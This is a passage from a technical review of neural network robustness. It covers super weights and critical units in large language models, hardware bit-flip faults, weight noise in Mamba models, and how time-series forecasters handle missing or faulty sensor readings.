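| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
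| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in humans. In a smaller set of texts, 50 of 306 human samples matched the pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 model samples did. Some of the gap in repetition may arise because the models always chose the most probable token, which encourages loops. Roll and colleagues found lesions whose symptoms were closer to one type of human aphasia than to another, but such symptoms can still differ greatly from human ones overall.

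*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direct search for human-like damage. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia, and the garbled text of broken models. They then silenced attention heads until the classifier placed the model's answer in the intended category, and restored any heads that did not need to be silenced. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 percent of the damaged models' answers.

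Lesions chosen to make a model's answer on one task resemble Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia reproduced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. The two kinds of lesion shared a median of 54 percent of the heads in the smaller one. The models still had general language problems on the new prompts, getting a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition items right, compared with 8.5 before the damage. The search had found heads that mattered for language, but the type of aphasia was mostly specific to the single answer used to select them.

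## Neurons and weights a language model cannot lose

Transformers can often survive the loss of a whole layer, but zeroing a single weight can ruin some of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues found such a weight in Llama-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and called it a super weight (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, 2024). For comparison, they removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight.

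| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Super weight removed, its large activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

The super weight matters largely because it produces an activation (an internal value) hundreds of times larger than most others, and the rest of the network has learned to use that activation.

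### How the down-projection creates a huge value

All the super weights that Yu and colleagues list are in down-projections, mostly in early layers. In Llama models, a feedforward block computes

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

where h is the block's input after normalization. The gate and up matrices each turn h into a longer list of numbers. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The block then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the down-projection turns the product into the block's output.

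If one entry of h has a large value x, both lists grow in proportion to x, so their product grows as x². Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, proved that for large positive x the output approaches

y ≈ x² Σ_j α_j ω_j

where ω_j is column j of the down-projection, rescaled to length 1. The coefficient α_j is the product of the gate weight and the up weight that connect the large entry to unit j, multiplied by the column's original length. It is zero if the gate weight is not positive.

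In Llama-3.2-1B, one of the 8,192 columns accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients. Most of that column's weight falls on a few channels (positions in the residual stream's vector), so the block adds a huge value to those channels. In one five-token example, the first token's input to the block was 8.8 in channel 894 and below 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.1 in channel 894. Only the first token developed huge activations, which can reach about 400 in this model.

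To check that channel 894 caused the huge activations, Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers. Moving the largest number to channel 894 produced huge activations, while moving it to either of two other channels did not. In all six models they examined, they found a similar controlling channel in one of the first five layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that large activations first emerge at a single layer in models of different sizes and families.

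In Llama-2-7B, two columns of the down-projection dominate, and one of them contains the super weight that Yu and colleagues had found by another method. They run one prompt through the model and look for a spike in the down-projection's input and another in its output. If unit k has the huge input and channel j the huge output, then

y_j ≈ W_jk z_k

where z_k is the value of unit k and W_jk is the super weight.

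### Why every token depends on it

Residual connections carry the large activation through the later layers. It usually belongs to the first token, which every later token can attend to. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first token received 89 percent of the attention in the layer after the one that created the large activation. When Mao and colleagues changed the first token's value in channel 894 from 8.8 to −7.5 or lower, that share fell to about 46 percent. Attention weights add up to 1, so the lost share goes to other tokens, giving their content more weight in the average. A fault at one position can therefore disturb the predictions at all later positions.

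Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the large activation, to test how much of the damage comes from losing that activation. This recovered about 43 percent of the lost accuracy, but two of the seven test scores in that condition match the undamaged model's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is 31 percent. The super weight also affects the same channel at every other token, which may account for some of the remaining damage.

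Without its super weight, Llama-7B is more likely to predict common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81 percent. With the weight removed, its top prediction was "the", with a probability of 9 percent.

This dependence may not be inevitable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with an optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) chosen to avoid such outliers. After training on a trillion tokens, the model did not have the usual outliers. Only a lesion test could show whether it also lacks critical weights.

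### Three to 45 critical units

Qin and colleagues searched 21 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for the units whose loss would cripple them. They first ranked the units by their sensitivity to noise in the input:

Imp(s) = (1/K) Σ_k |A_s(x) − A_s(x + 5ε_k)|

Here A_s is the output of unit s, x is the numerical form of a 30-token text, and ε_k is random noise, drawn K = 100 times. They then zeroed the top unit, the top two, and so on, until perplexity was at least ten times its original value.

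| Model | Units removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.1 | 1,280 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

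Larger models did not consistently need more lesions. Three units were enough in both the smallest and the largest model, and Qwen2.5-32B needed the most, at 45. Some of the damaged models did much worse than guessing. Giving equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B's vocabulary would produce a perplexity of 128,256. After losing four units, the model had a perplexity of about 1.6 million, so it must have assigned extremely low probabilities to many correct tokens.

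The collapse was usually sudden. When asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave "Paris" a probability of 74 percent with one critical unit removed, 46 percent with two removed, and 0.0005 percent with three removed, at which point 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any three of four critical units raised perplexity from 13.5 to at most 30.2, but removing all four raised it to about 387,000. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining units compensate until too few are left, though their experiments do not show how.

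Most of the critical units were in down-projections, in layers near the beginning or end of the network. Texts in five languages led to the same units in a given model, provided the texts were longer than ten tokens. Removing up to 1,000 units from three of the largest models raised perplexity only gradually when the units were chosen at random or by the size of their activations or gradients.

Removing the 1,000 most sensitive units from the gate and up matrices raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B. Qin and colleagues call the effect of removing units from these matrices mild, but both increases exceed their tenfold threshold for collapse.

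Their percentages are also hard to interpret. They describe the three units in the 72-billion-parameter model as 3 out of 1.1 billion neurons, but the basis for that total is unclear. By the same method, Llama-3.2-1B would have about 62 million neurons, but the wide layers of its feedforward blocks contain only about 131,000 units. Four units are still a tiny share of the smaller total.

Models that divide their feedforward blocks into experts can also depend heavily on a few of those experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative.

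### Super weights in ten models

In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the super weight test on ten models. For five of them they zeroed coordinates that they attribute to Yu and colleagues:

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
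| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

All five collapsed, as measured by perplexity. The 2024 list does not include Llama-3-8B, so it is unclear where that model's three coordinates came from, but zeroing them clearly ruined the model.

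OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, even though its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold. The test counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the right option can still rank first if damage makes all of them thousands of times less probable. Writing a sentence is harder because the model has to pick each correct token from its whole vocabulary.

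In the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. The result also refutes the idea that a weight's size indicates its importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at about 1.2, were larger than those in OLMo-1B, at 0.83, but zeroing them had no effect. Similarly, removing 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B did no harm.

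Subramanian and colleagues did not search these five models for activation spikes, so their result does not rule out critical weights in them. Qin and colleagues tested versions of three of the five that were trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B each collapsed after losing 4 units, and Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed after losing 11. These tests removed whole units, so it is unknown whether losing one or two individual weights would be enough.

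Training can also compensate for the loss of a super weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting one from OLMo-1B and then training a small correction to a single row of its matrix. The correction recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance without recreating the original weight.

### One bit flip per trial

Hardware faults hit critical weights only by chance. Huang and colleagues measured the average effect of such faults in three models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, on 13 tasks in reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. In each trial, they flipped one bit at a random place, either in an intermediate value (a computation fault) or in a weight (a memory fault). They repeated the test ten times for each question and setting. The table shows average accuracy for the three models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and on the programming test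 HumanEval.

| When the flip occurred | BoolQ, computation | BoolQ, memory | HumanEval, computation | HumanEval, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| While reading the prompt | 82.8% | 82.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| At the first token | 79.5% | 83.1% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| At a later token | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

BoolQ lost about 4 points on average, the most of any multiple-choice task, and HumanEval lost about 5, the most of any task that requires longer answers. Flips did the most damage at the first token. On BoolQ that token is the whole answer, so later flips cannot matter, while in a program it influences everything that follows. The small losses measured for later flips on HumanEval probably understate the damage, because the randomly chosen step could fall after a short answer had already ended.

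The location of the flip also mattered. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits at the first token of Phi's answers to ARC, another set of science questions, accuracy was between 81.3 and 82.2 percent for the first 29 blocks and about 80.3 percent for the last three. Later blocks can shrink an early error, but few blocks remain to correct an error near the end. In contrast, early damage was worst when Jankowski and colleagues removed connections from DistilBERT. The results probably differ because removing many connections destroys information that later layers need, while a single flip usually adds only a small disturbance.

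Within the last block, flips in the down-projection did the most harm, reducing BoolQ accuracy from between 82 and 85 percent to 76.8 percent in Phi, 72.1 percent in DeepSeek and 74.6 percent in Gemma. Huang and colleagues argue that the down-projection concentrates errors because it compresses many values into fewer. But their tool flips computed values after each operation, so the compression has already happened when the error is introduced. A simpler explanation is that the error goes straight into the residual stream, with almost no computation left before the prediction.

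### How errors pass from token to token

A bit flip can affect later tokens through the text, the weights or the key-value cache. To test the cache separately, Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in it. This lowered ARC accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on average, a smaller drop than flips in the weights caused. The effect again varied widely. Accuracy was 82.5 percent with flips in one layer of Phi's cache and 73.3 percent with flips in the next.

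The number format affects how large an error a bit flip can cause. The models tolerated flips best when they stored values as integers, then as 16-bit floating point, then as 32-bit floating point, and worst with bfloat16, another 16-bit format. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16, compared with 32,768 in the ordinary 16-bit format. The 32-bit format allows equally large errors, but a random flip is less likely to hit the exponent, which takes up 8 of its 32 bits, compared with 8 of 16 in bfloat16.

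Because the first token is important, Huang and colleagues tried generating it twice and starting over if the two versions differed. The check detected 82 percent of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by about 3 percent, but it missed some faults that had corrupted the cache, since both versions then used the same wrong context.

Faults in the processor's instructions can also crash the program. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* reports tests on six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. A run counted as abnormal if it crashed or if any output token changed. The share of abnormal runs rose from 21.7 percent with one fault to 85.6 percent with eight. If each fault independently had a 21.7 percent chance of making a run abnormal, eight faults would make 85.9 percent of runs abnormal, so the rise can be explained without a threshold at which the models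 collapse.

Crashes became the main outcome as faults accumulated. The operator can see a crash and run the model again. Silent errors came mostly from wrong numerical values, and the layer that produces the final token scores was the most vulnerable component.

### A rare flip that ruins the model

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested OPT-125M, a small Meta language model, for rare failures. They stored its weights as 8-bit integers, flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0003, and repeated the test 500 times. Perplexity stayed near its normal level in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst.

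They then traced some of the failures to individual flips that could reproduce the collapse alone. The affected weights all read the same channel, number 706. For a weight error ΔW and an input x, the output changes by

Δy = x ΔW

The input in channel 706 reached about 6, while inputs in neighboring channels were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. The same weight error therefore changed the output at least 30 times as much in channel 706 as in most of its neighbors. A network may need the weights that produce such large activations, and the activations also amplify the effect of errors in the weights that multiply them.

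The 26 failures are 5 percent of the trials, not of the flips. OPT-125M has about 85 million weights of the kind tested, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. If a single flip caused each failure, about one flip in 4 million was catastrophic. An experiment with 100,000 single flips would then have a 97 percent chance of finding no catastrophic flips.

### Weight noise in Mamba

Analog chips disturb all of a model's weights slightly instead of changing a few drastically. In *HPD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulated this noise in Mamba and Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0 to 0.05, the perplexity of the smallest Mamba model increased from about 36 to 45. Larger models in both families had lower perplexity without noise, and noise raised it less.

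Feng and colleagues also added noise to one kind of component at a time. The output projection was by far the most sensitive, and perplexity rose steeply at noise levels of 0.03 and 0.04. This projection returns each block's result to the residual stream, as the down-projection does in a transformer. Noise in the final blocks also did more harm than noise elsewhere.

The matrix that controls how the hidden state decays was much less sensitive. This is surprising because the model reuses the matrix at every step, so an error in it could build up along the sequence. Such errors would stay bounded if the decay factors remained below 1 after the disturbance, but Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

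### Average tolerance and rare collapse

A model can tolerate almost all random damage and still depend on a single weight. Suppose an experimenter removes a random 1 percent of Llama-7B's weights in each trial, and only the loss of its super weight does any harm. In 1 percent of trials, accuracy falls from 70.1 to 35.1 percent and perplexity rises from 5.67 to 1,211, while the rest show no change. Averaged over all trials, accuracy falls by only about a third of a point, which is easy to miss, and perplexity triples to 17.7, which is far from the typical result. The worst result and the share of trials that collapse would be more informative than either average.

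Size protects a model better against small errors in many weights than against the loss of a few important units. Small independent errors partly cancel, which may be why larger Mamba models handled noise better. But losing three units crippled a transformer with 72 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues' noise test could not have revealed whether Mamba depends on a few units in this way, because it changed every weight slightly and removed none. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's worst-case bounds cover the loss of the most important units, but they are too pessimistic to predict the effect of a random fault.

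Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model, so protecting the known ones with spare copies would take little memory. The copies would not prevent a bit flip from turning an ordinary weight into a huge one. In floating-point models, a simple range check could catch many such flips, because a weight of 32,768 is obviously wrong when the largest genuine ones are around 1. The flips that Liu and Chen found are harder to detect, because a corrupted 8-bit weight still has a value within the normal range.

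## Missing and faulty readings in time series

A sensor fault can leave a gap in a forecasting model's input history or put a wrong number in it. A gap is easier to deal with because the system can detect which reading is missing, then fill it in or flag it in the network's input.

### Filling a gap

Suppose a thermometer reports 20 and 21 degrees, misses two readings and then reports 24. Carrying the last value forward fills the gap with 21 and 21, which is what a stuck sensor would have reported. Linear interpolation draws a straight line across the gap and gives 22 and 23. It needs a reading after the gap, so it can't fill a gap that reaches the present, where a forecast starts. Seasonal filling copies the reading from the same hour of another day or week.

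Learned imputers are networks trained to reconstruct hidden values. SAITS does this with attention, and BRITS with a recurrent network that reads the series in both directions. Both must be trained on data from the series they will repair. TabPFN-TS is pretrained and needs no such training. It represents each time step by its position in the series and in the daily and weekly cycles, then uses the surviving readings to infer how the values depend on these features.

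The forecaster also needs a mask to distinguish measurements from filled-in estimates. The mask is a second series that holds a 1 where a reading arrived and a 0 where it did not.

### Masks and decay in GRU-D

The best-known early model to build on masks is GRU-D, which Che, Purushotham and colleagues introduced in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016). It extends the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of LSTM. For each variable, GRU-D keeps the mask m_t and the time δ_t since the last reading before step t. From δ_t it computes a decay factor between 0 and 1:

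γ_t = exp(−max(0, w δ_t + b))

Training sets w and b, so the network learns how quickly each variable goes out of date. The value that enters the network is

x̂_t = m_t x_t + (1 − m_t) (γ_t x_last + (1 − γ_t) x_mean)

where x_last is the last reading and x_mean the variable's average in the training data. A reading that arrives passes through unchanged. In a gap, the input starts near the last reading and drifts toward the average. With a last reading of 21 degrees, an average of 15, w = 0.2 and b = 0, the inputs are:

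| Hours since last reading | Decay factor | GRU-D input | Last value carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 19.9 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 18.3 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 15.8 | 21 |

The hidden state decays too, with its own learned factors γʰ, before the GRU updates it:

ĥ_{t−1} = γʰ_t ⊙ h_{t−1}
h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ ĥ_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

Here h̃_t is the proposed new content and z_t is the gate that controls how much of it is written. Both depend on the mask as well as on x̂_t, so the network can learn to write less when its input is an estimate. The decay compounds over a gap. With w = 0.1 and b = 0 for the hidden state, three missed hourly readings multiply the old state by e^−0.1, e^−0.2 and e^−0.3, which leaves 55 percent of it.

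Che and colleagues designed GRU-D for hospital records, where a gap can be informative because doctors order a test when they suspect a problem. A network that learns this pattern could make wrong predictions when a gap has a different cause, such as a broken monitor.

### Forecasters that accept gaps directly

Many current forecasters accept series with missing readings without filling them in first. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of such models. The first, t0-alpha, is a transformer with 102 million parameters that can forecast series from datasets it never trained on. It splits the history into patches of 32 consecutive steps and turns each patch into one vector. The input for each patch is three rows of 32 numbers: the rescaled readings, their positions within the patch, and a mask that marks which readings are missing. The model leaves missing readings out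 of the running mean and standard deviation it uses for rescaling.

The network has to learn from examples how to treat gaps because it has no separate decay equation for them. During training, Meyer and colleagues blanked random spans of 1 to 16 whole patches, a method from TiRex.

A test published in September 2026 compared t0-alpha, TiRex and Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster from Amazon. It covered 12 datasets, including electricity use, taxi traffic, restaurant sales and covid deaths, with 10 to 75 percent of the history removed. The gaps were either scattered readings or contiguous blocks, which imitate sensor outages, and were the same for all three models. Forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the predicted distribution with the actual value. The table shows each model's error as a multiple of its error on the unaltered history.

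| Gaps | Model | 10% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Scattered | Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Scattered | TiRex | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Blocks | t0-alpha | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Blocks | Chronos-2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Blocks | TiRex | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

All three models degraded gracefully. Chronos-2 lost the least accuracy in nearly every condition, partly because it was run on all the series of a dataset together, so readings in one series could make up for gaps in another. The losses are relative to each model's error on clean data, but these baselines are probably similar, since the three models' clean errors on the full benchmark differ by less than 2 percent.

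### Why scattered gaps cost a forecaster more

Scattered gaps did more harm than blocks for every model at every rate, which Meyer and colleagues had not expected. A scattered gap has nearby readings on both sides, so it would seem to destroy less information.

Scattered and block gaps may affect patch-based models differently because they distribute the missing readings differently across patches. If 10 percent of readings are missing at random, a 32-step patch has a 3 percent chance of being complete. If the same number are missing in long blocks, close to 90 percent of patches are complete. When 75 percent of readings are missing, scattered gaps leave about 8 readings in a typical patch, while long blocks leave up to a quarter of patches complete and most of the others empty.

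The results fit this explanation fairly well. Scattered gaps should do the most harm relative to blocks when few readings are missing, because that is when they damage many more patches than blocks do. With 10 percent of readings missing, scattered gaps added two to six times as much error as blocks, but with 75 percent missing, they added only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much. Varying the patch size would have tested the explanation directly, but Meyer and colleagues did not do this.

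Training may also contribute. t0-alpha and TiRex were trained with whole patches blanked out, which prepares them for blocks of missing readings but not for scattered gaps. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chronos-2 was trained to predict a future window from a history, without random blanking, and scattered gaps also reduced its accuracy more than blocks did.

### One dataset in twelve

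The effect varied widely between datasets. With 75 percent of readings missing at random, the error on covid deaths rose 6.5-fold for t0-alpha, 5.7-fold for TiRex and 4.4-fold for Chronos-2, while the error on frequently sampled data from computer operations barely changed. Without the covid data, the averages for scattered gaps at 75 percent would fall from 1.56 to about 1.37 for t0-alpha, from 1.50 to 1.33 for TiRex and from 1.27 to 1.13 for Chronos-2. The covid data could therefore account for much of the difference between scattered gaps and blocks at that rate.

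Meyer and colleagues attribute the covid result to the shortness of the series, which has 182 daily values, so only about 45 remain after 75 percent are removed. Another of their tests casts doubt on this explanation. With only the latest 64 days, t0-alpha's error was 22 percent lower than with the full history, because the early pandemic was a poor guide to what followed. A short history was therefore no handicap as long as it was recent and complete. Random removal of 75 percent leaves only about 16 of those 64 days, and the loss of recent readings may cause the harm.

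How much history a forecasting model can lose also depends on the sampling rate. With only the latest 64 readings, t0-alpha's error rose by 42 percent on hourly data but by 3.7 percent on daily and slower data. Sixty-four hourly readings cover fewer than three daily cycles, while 64 daily readings cover nine weekly cycles.

### Why blocks are harder to fill

Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?*, compared 11 ways of filling gaps on 33 datasets, with about 1.3 million four-week windows. They removed 50 or 70 percent of the readings at random, or two or four whole days, and measured the error on the missing values. The table gives the errors, in standard deviations of the data, for the hourly energy demand of 91 US commercial buildings.

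| Method | 50% scattered | 70% scattered | Two days | Four days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 0.391 | 0.545 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| Linear interpolation | 0.229 | 0.330 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| Seasonal filling | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.478 | 0.473 |
| SAITS | 0.241 | 0.309 | 0.399 | 0.405 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.171 | 0.223 | 0.272 | 0.280 |

Here, day-long blocks of missing readings were harder to fill than scattered gaps for every method except seasonal filling, although the blocks removed only 7 or 14 percent of the window. A straight line works across an hour or two but misses the daily cycle in a 24-hour gap. The number of missing days made almost no difference, probably because each was a separate gap of the same length. Seasonal filling, which uses readings from the same hour of other days, did better on blocks because those readings were usually available, whereas scattered removal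 often took them as well.

A strong daily rhythm can make scattered gaps harder than missing days for some methods. On pedestrian counts in Melbourne, TabPFN-TS had an error of 0.200 when 70 percent of readings were missing at scattered times, but 0.172 and 0.178 when whole days were missing.

TabPFN-TS had the lowest average error, at 0.293, compared with 0.386 for SAITS, 0.506 for linear interpolation and 0.611 for carrying the last value forward. Learned imputers were not always better than simple rules. CSDI, which generates the missing values by gradually removing noise, averaged 0.664. On a single series of weekly births with half the readings missing, its error was 12.0, compared with 0.332 for linear interpolation.

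Measurements from another instrument help most when gaps are long. When Le Naour and colleagues gave TabPFN-TS the wind speed, its error on two missing days of French wind power fell from 0.470 to 0.275. When half the readings were missing at scattered times, adding wind speed did not reduce the error, because the neighboring power readings already provided enough information. The wind speed data had no gaps, so this is a favorable case.

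The imputation benchmark and the t0 test produce opposite rankings largely because they measure different tasks. An imputer has to recover the missing values, and the middle of a long gap is far from any reading. A forecaster has to predict what comes after the history, so it can do without one day's readings if the other days show the level and the daily cycle. But if the missing block is at the end of the history, the forecaster has to predict further ahead. Meyer and colleagues also removed equal numbers of readings in both patterns, while Le Naour and colleagues did not.

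Scattered gaps are the easiest to interpolate and the most damaging to patch-based forecasters when left unfilled, so interpolating them before forecasting might recover some of the lost accuracy. Neither study tested this.

### Four kinds of undeclared fault

A mask is no help when a broken sensor keeps reporting, because the false reading arrives like any other. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, published a benchmark for such faults in June 2026. Its central tool is the fault operator, a rule that turns a clean history X into a corrupted one:

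X̃ = T_Θ(X)

The parameters Θ describe the fault in practical terms, such as when it starts, how long it lasts, which variables it affects and how large it is. The forecaster f reads X̃, but the benchmark scores f(X̃) against the clean future Y. Zhao and colleagues defined four modes:

- A *time-warped shock* adds a brief event, such as a spike or a short overload, to one stretch of the history. It then shifts, stretches or compresses that stretch in time, as a faulty data buffer might.
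- A *dependency fracture* picks variables that normally move together and gives them a shared event with the wrong delays, strengths or signs. Each series looks plausible alone, but their relationship is false.
- *Regime-transition missingness* changes the trend, cycle and noise from some point τ onward and removes blocks of readings, mostly around the change. The trend T_t becomes T_t + Δ_β (t − τ) + Δ_b, so the series jumps by Δ_b and then moves further away at every step.
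- A *cascading failure* starts with a drifting, saturated, coarse or stuck sensor. Its error spreads with a delay to variables that normally depend on it, and some of their readings then go missing.

The benchmark does not place these faults at random. It scores candidate windows of the history by

S(W) = λ₁ S_cp + λ₂ S_per + λ₃ S_var + λ₄ S_pred

The first three terms raise the score of windows that contain a change in behavior, lie near the peak or trough of a cycle, or fluctuate strongly. The last term measures how much a reference model's forecast changes when the window is hidden. The benchmark then draws one of the highest-scoring windows.

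### Accurate forecasters with enormous errors

Zhao and colleagues tested 21 forecasters on six datasets of electricity use, transformer measurements and weather, at five difficulty levels. Each combination of dataset, mode and level had 20 pairs of clean and faulted histories. The models took 336 steps as input and predicted the next 96. Three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had no training on these datasets. The other learned models were trained on each dataset.

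| Mode | Typical rise in error | Cases with at least a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | 3.7% | 0 |
| Dependency fracture | 0.1% | 0 |
| Regime-transition missingness | about 18,000% | 537 of 625 |
| Cascading failure | about 1,400% | 347 of 625 |

The next table gives mean squared errors for some of the models, averaged over all modes and levels. Zhao and colleagues computed the ratio of faulted to clean error for each dataset before averaging, so it differs from the ratio of the average errors.

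| Model | Clean error | Faulted error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 54.6 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555.2 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 272.3 |
| Chronos (pretrained) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512.5 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 365.6 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 105.7 |

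The results only partly support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that pretrained models are among the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile under faults. On clean data, TimesFM had the second-lowest error of the 21 models, but Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th. These three pretrained models had the largest errors under faults and the largest ratios of faulted to clean error. But in the study's robustness ranking, which uses the median relative rise in error, TimesFM was 18th, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th. iTransformer, which is not pretrained, came last.

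Across all the models, the rankings by clean accuracy and by robustness had a correlation of −0.54. Some negative correlation is likely with any relative measure, because a lower clean error raises the ratio of faulted to clean error. TimesFM's ratio was 2,090 on the electricity data and 334 on one of the transformer datasets, although its faulted error was slightly lower on the electricity data, at 214 against 234. The ratio was higher only because the clean error was about 0.10 instead of 0.70. Zhao and colleagues instead link the extreme ratios to the 321 variables in the electricity data.

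### What a false trend does to a forecast

The simplest forecast repeats the last reading, so its error indicates whether a fault changed that reading. Its typical error did not change under shocks and fractures, so those faults usually did not affect the last reading. Under the other two fault modes, the error rose so much that the last reading must have been wrong by roughly 16 units, compared with the forecast's ordinary error of about 1.1. A fault that large, if still present when the forecast begins, misleads any model that relies on the recent level.

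The pretrained models' errors on faulted series were only 18 to 28 percent higher than the error from repeating the last value. The models may have followed the false level and then extended the false trend. Even at the lowest difficulty, TimesFM had an error of 12.3, about the same as the 12.2 from repeating the last value.

Placing faults in the most predictive window probably explains little of this. Shocks and fractures also went into high-scoring windows, yet they raised no model's typical error by more than 18 percent. Whether the fault lasts until the end of the history seems to matter much more. A version of the benchmark with randomly placed faults would settle the question, but Zhao and colleagues did not run one.

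They suggest that pretrained models rely on learned expectations, such as regular cycles, that fail when a fault alters the series. Rescaling may be a simpler explanation. Many forecasters, including t0, standardize each history by its own mean and spread, then reverse the scaling on the forecast, so a false level in the history carries over into the prediction. A pretrained model needs a step like this because it must infer the normal range of an unfamiliar series from the history alone. An LSTM or GRU trained on the dataset can learn that range, and its units saturate when an input is extreme. Training the same LSTM with and without rescaling would test this explanation.

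The scores of the LSTM and GRU may also be flat because both networks respond weakly to recent readings in general. On clean data, both beat a forecast that repeats the last value, but the LSTM's error was 63 percent higher than that of N-BEATS.

Another possible explanation is disorder in a model's internal states, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue makes the model less reliable under noise. In *From Observations to States*, they found that accurate forecasters can have disordered states. In iTransformer, the average distance between the internal vectors of neighboring time steps was 94.0, compared with 12.9 for the readings themselves. Such disorder can't explain the whole TS-Fault ranking, because DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, came second to last.

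### When the change is real

Unlike added noise, the dependency fracture tests the relationship between variables. Its negligible effect is hard to interpret. Some of the models forecast each variable separately, so a false relationship can't mislead them. iTransformer combines variables, but its typical error rose by only 2 percent, so either it hardly used the relationships or the fracture was too mild to affect it.

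The regime changes raise a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues motivate them with a power grid that enters emergency operation, where demand does follow a new pattern. But TS-Fault scores forecasts against a continuation of the old pattern, so a model that detects the change and extends it gets a huge error, while a model that ignores it scores well. The ranking might be reversed if the change were real, and nothing in the corrupted history reliably distinguishes the two cases. TS-Fault therefore measures how strongly forecasters follow a large recent change, which is a weakness only if the change is false.

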